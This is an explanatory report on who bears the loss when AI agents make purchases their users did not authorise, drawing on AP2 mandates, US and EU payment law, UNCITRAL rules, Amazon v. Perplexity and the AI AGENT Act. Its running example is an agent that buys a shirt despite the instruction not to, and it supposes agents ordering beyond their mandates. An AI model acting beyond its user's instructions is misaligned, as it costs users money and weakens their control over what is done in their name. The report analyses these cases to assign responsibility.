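A shopper asks an AI agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) uses this case to show how a dispute can stall even when every company has kept accurate records. The retailer can show that the order came through the shopper's account, the agent provider can show her instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge, but none of these records connects the charge to the task she gave the agent.

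The agent could buy the shirt because it had an older, broader permission. The shopper may have let it use her account with the retailer weeks earlier, and its access token still covered checkout. Her instruction not to buy stayed on the provider's systems, so the retailer saw only a valid token and filled the order.

### Luitel's five requirements

Luitel would require five things before companies let agents act across their systems:

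1. The provider signs a record that ties together the shopper's account, the agent that took the job, and the task.
2. The record sets limits for that task. For the shirt, these might be 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no passing of buying power to another agent.
3. A task reference, a random label for one job, appears in the records of every company involved.
4. The retailer checks the proposed purchase against the limits before it takes the order.
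5. Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

With these in place, the retailer would have refused the order. The task reference does not grant permission by itself. Luitel wants the reference to expire soon, because companies can use even a random label to link a person's activities.

The provider could still get the limits wrong, and the shopper might not notice when she approves them. Luitel therefore has the provider keep the shopper's original words too, so that an investigator can compare them with the limits.

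### What AP2's dispute check covers

AP2 supplies part of this evidence through its mandates and receipts. Suppose the manufacturer disputes the card payment for the pumps. Let *J* be the order with the supplier's signature, and let *C* and *P* be the closed Checkout and Payment Mandates. An investigator who has all three, plus the two receipts, takes these steps under AP2:

1. Repeat the supplier's original checks on *C*, including any limits the manager set in advance.
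2. Recompute the order's hash, *h*, from *J* itself, without relying on the value in the mandate.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt contains the hash of *C*.
4. Check *P* against *h*, to confirm that the payment was for this order.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt contains the hash of *P*.

If every step succeeds, the investigator can use the mandates as evidence of what the manager approved and what each company saw.

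| Luitel's requirement | What AP2 supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Account, agent and task tied together | A signed mandate, which names the agent's key if the user is away | Proof from the user herself, if platform A signs for her |
| Limits for the task | Limits on goods, payees and price | The user's original words |
| A link across companies | The order's hash in both mandates | A link to what the agent read and did before the order |
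| A check before each action | Checks before the purchase | Checks on earlier steps, such as searching |
| Records that reveal changes | Signatures on mandates and receipts | Rules on how long to keep them and how to get them |

The supplier and the purchasing agent may be the only parties able to produce the Checkout Mandate. If the supplier won't cooperate and platform A has deleted the agent's files, the card network has a hash of the order but not the order itself. AP2 suggests that a company could one day use that hash to request the missing mandate automatically, but version 0.2 doesn't include this.

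AP2 also doesn't determine who bears the loss. It produces no evidence when an agent fills in an ordinary checkout page, which may be how the shirt order was placed.

### When an order binds the buyer

Contract law has to settle what the protocols leave open. In US law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else with their consent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in this sense. On this view, the manufacturer placed the order itself, using software, so it owes the money for the pumps.

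Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, such a contract cannot be challenged solely because software made it, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

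Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and a court can accept any kind of proof of this, including proof that a security procedure worked. A signed request or a mandate could therefore help the supplier show that the manufacturer placed the order, but neither statute makes the signature conclusive proof.

An order can also bind a company that never approved it. Suppose the manufacturer privately tells its purchasing manager to spend no more than 30,000 dollars, but she orders 40,000 dollars of pumps. Under the rule of apparent authority, the order binds the manufacturer if something it said or did led the supplier to reasonably believe she had the power to place the order. Making her its purchasing manager may be enough. The rule would also cover the procurement firm, since a company can legally be an agent.

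A supplier could argue that the purchasing agent appeared to have authority to place the order, although courts have yet to settle whether apparent authority extends to software. The manufacturer gave the agent a token with the scope `orders:create`, and the supplier could not see a limit that only platform A held. The argument fails if the supplier received a mandate for 200 pumps and accepted an order for 300. A spending limit therefore protects the manufacturer better when the supplier can read it, although revealing the maximum price weakens the agent's bargaining position.

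The shopper with the unwanted shirt may find the purchase hard to dispute because the retailer never saw her instruction. UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with a seller's software, such as typing 20 shirts instead of 2, if the site gave them no chance to correct the error. But the rule covers errors the individual made, and in this case the shopper's agent made the error.

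Sellers are responsible for their software too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same defence would probably also fail for a pump supplier whose AI sales agent falsely said that a model was out of production.

### Orders that nobody expected

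In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. If they haven't, each action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose.

Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 20,000 pumps for 4 million dollars, and the manufacturer has never bought more than 200. The supplier should suspect an error and would have trouble enforcing the contract. The rule helps less when the agent acts on a false claim and buys the 230-dollar pump, because the manager had approved that model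 and price.

Existing law can make a surprising trade hard to undo. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had broken its contract by doing so. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended, since the programs could only follow fixed rules. That test is hard to apply to a language model because its developer doesn't choose the prices it offers.

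### Refunds for unauthorised payments

A buyer may also be able to get the money back from the bank or card company. Different rules apply to different kinds of payment:

| Payment | Main rule | Payer's usual share of an unauthorised payment | Time to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card, US consumer | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | 50 dollars if she reports a lost card within two business days of learning of the loss, up to 500 after that | 60 days from the statement, or she may owe for later transfers |
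| Credit card, US | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | At most 50 dollars | No fixed limit for this cap |
| Card or transfer, EU consumer | Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) | At most 50 euros, unless she was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud | 13 months |
| Bank transfer, US company | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Possibly all of it | One year |

The shopper first has to show that the payment was unauthorised. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives her debit card to someone who then spends more than she allowed is fully liable until she tells her bank that this person may no longer use the card. A bank could apply the same reasoning to an agent provider that holds her card details. If a court instead treats the agent as her tool, the bank could argue that she made the payment herself.

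The credit card rule does not treat a charge as unauthorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so a bank could argue that the shopper gave the agent apparent authority by letting it use the card. Even if she wins, the statute lets the bank charge her up to 50 dollars, which is more than the shirt cost. Visa and Mastercard voluntarily promise cardholders zero liability in most cases of unauthorised use, which gives her more protection than the statute does.

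EU law protects her better. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank's record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she consented. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day. She may not need to argue about consent, because EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

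The US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that existing rules on unauthorised payments only partly fit software that acts by itself. Its example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. Most people would call this a bad choice, but the payment rules were written mainly for theft.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for a purely financial loss such as an unwanted purchase.

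### Whether a shopping agent has to identify itself

A shop can't apply special rules to agents unless it can recognise them. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's store. The dispute centres on Perplexity's decision not to identify the assistant in the User-Agent line that a browser sends to websites. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if Perplexity had identified it there.

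Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer hacking. On 9 March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The browser runs on the user's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. On these facts, the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

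Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August opinion returned the case to the district court, so there is no final judgment.

The ruling doesn't give AI agents a right to conceal what they are when they shop. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law. The pump supplier could make signed requests a condition of its trade accounts and close any account that breaks the rule.

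The ruling also may not cover the purchasing agent if platform A runs it on its own servers, because those servers would contact the supplier directly, which Perplexity's did not. Smith declined to say what would happen if Perplexity had more control over the assistant. An agent provider that ignores a supplier's refusal would therefore take a greater legal risk than the outcome for Perplexity suggests.

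### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would instead require large online platforms to let users send agents to act for them on the same terms as the users themselves. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes a separate "door" for agents, where a platform could demand security measures and block malicious agents. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

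The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would require these agents to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep real-time records that the user can request. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only if the user expressly allowed it, and the second agent would owe the same duties. Terms of service couldn't remove any of these requirements.

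The shirt purchase would breach the duty to follow directions. But for FTC enforcement, the draft attributes violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice", so one unwanted shirt might not lead to a penalty. As introduced, the bill doesn't settle when an agent legally binds its user, or how buyers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. Luitel adds that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the records of all three companies.

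The draft would also do little for the pump order. It applies to consumer-facing services with more than 50 million US customers, and few pump suppliers have that many.

Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, 2026). Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

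### NIST and the FIDO Alliance

The bill would give the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that had already started on some of it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February concept paper, proposes a project to test how existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, could identify agents and control what they do. The paper's questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to connect that action to a person's approval.

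Those questions fit the pump order, but the project would at first cover only agents inside organisations, where the same company can monitor the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave out external agents from untrusted sources and say later stages could address public-facing agents. This limit makes the project easier to finish, but a supplier dealing with an unknown company's purchasing agent will get little direct help from it.

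The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, describes a planned project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to demonstrate how to identify agents and control their access. The practice guide envisaged in the concept paper would include working examples, and companies would not have to follow it.

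In April the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a programme for agents that cross company boundaries and set up a group on how agents prove their identity and authority, alongside its work on payments. Its payments group will evaluate AP2 and Verifiable Intent and develop them further, according to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. The final specifications may therefore differ from both. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), published in September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described the main tasks as work ahead. For now, a company that wants to use mandates has to build on the drafts that Google and Mastercard contributed.

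### Voluntary standards and legal duties

Industry groups have good reasons to want to write the technical rules. They know the payment systems, their standards can work in many countries, and they can correct a faulty specification in weeks. Shikiar argues that no single company should vouch for every agent transaction and points to passkeys, which spread across billions of accounts through a shared standard. Kaushik adds that without coordination, protocols will describe consent and its limits in different ways, leaving investigators with evidence they can't compare. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange what a consumer authorised, a gap EMVCo's draft framework is meant to fill.

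The argument for legal duties is that a company can decline to join a standard, or join and then use its terms of service to make its customers bear the loss. The shirt buyer isn't part of a working group and can't negotiate with a provider. Duties that no contract can remove would protect her even from companies that prefer to keep poor records.

Laws can also come too early. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* says that conditions Warner's draft depends on, including protection for privacy and security, aren't yet in place. Under strict liability, whoever deploys an agent would pay for the harm it causes, even if they weren't at fault. Blycha and colleagues argue that this will discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose a legal registry that ties each agent to an identified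 person or company. They are promoting their own design, and they list testing it in practice as future work.

Past changes in card security suggest how to combine the two approaches. The US card networks got many shops to accept chip cards by changing who paid for fraud. From October 2015, a shop without a chip reader usually bore the loss from a counterfeit chip card. The EU used a similar incentive in PSD2. A payer who hasn't acted fraudulently owes nothing if her bank didn't require strong authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to her phone. The US rule came from private contracts and the EU rule from law, but both gave the company that could prevent the fraud a financial reason to do so.

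A similar rule for agents could make the retailer bear the loss if it accepts an order without checking the task's limits, and the provider bear the loss if it never sent them. The industry would still have to agree on a format for the limits, since it would be unfair to hold a retailer liable for ignoring limits its software couldn't read.

### The 40,000-dollar payment

Consumer rules mostly don't apply to the manufacturer. Suppose both companies are in the United States and the manufacturer pays by bank transfer. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so the middle column is a prediction from general rules:

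| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss | Evidence that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders 300 pumps, though the supplier received a mandate for 200 | The supplier, for the extra 100 | The signed mandate |
| The agent orders 300 pumps, and only platform A knew the limit | The manufacturer, which may have a claim against platform A | Platform A's record of the instructions |
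| The manager approves a wastewater pump by mistake | The manufacturer, unless the supplier had reason to know | The approval screen and the messages between the agents |
| The agent believes the supplier's false claim and overpays by 6,000 dollars | The supplier, if the manufacturer can prove the claim | A saved copy of the listing |
| The agent buys from two suppliers under one mandate | The manufacturer, which owes both | Both signed orders |
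| A thief puts another account number on the invoice | Usually the manufacturer | The invoice as sent and as received |
| A thief steals the agent's key and orders a transfer | Often the manufacturer | The bank's record of its checks |

The last two rows follow from Article 4A. If an instruction gives the supplier's name but a thief's account number, the receiving bank may rely on the number unless it knows that the two don't match. The manufacturer has then paid the thief and normally still owes the supplier 40,000 dollars, although some courts have put the loss on whichever company could best have prevented the fraud.

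If a thief uses a stolen key to place an order, liability depends on the security procedure that the manufacturer agreed on with its bank. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the bank can treat the order as the manufacturer's own. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the thief got in neither through anyone it had entrusted with its payments nor through a source it controlled. That may be impossible if the thief took the key from platform A, because the manufacturer had entrusted platform A with its payments.

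Before the agent makes any payments, the manufacturer can instruct its bank in writing to pay only listed accounts, and no more than 50,000 dollars at a time. If the bank accepts an order that breaks those limits, it generally can't rely on the security procedure to make the manufacturer bear the loss. The manufacturer should also keep the mandates, receipts and listings for at least four years, the usual time limit in US states for suing over a sale of goods.

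Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, record-keeping, notice of incidents and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. The liability clause deserves the closest reading because software companies often limit what they owe to the fees a customer paid over the past year. If the manufacturer pays platform A 300 dollars a month, such a clause would cap its claim at 3,600 dollars, less than a tenth of the pump payment.
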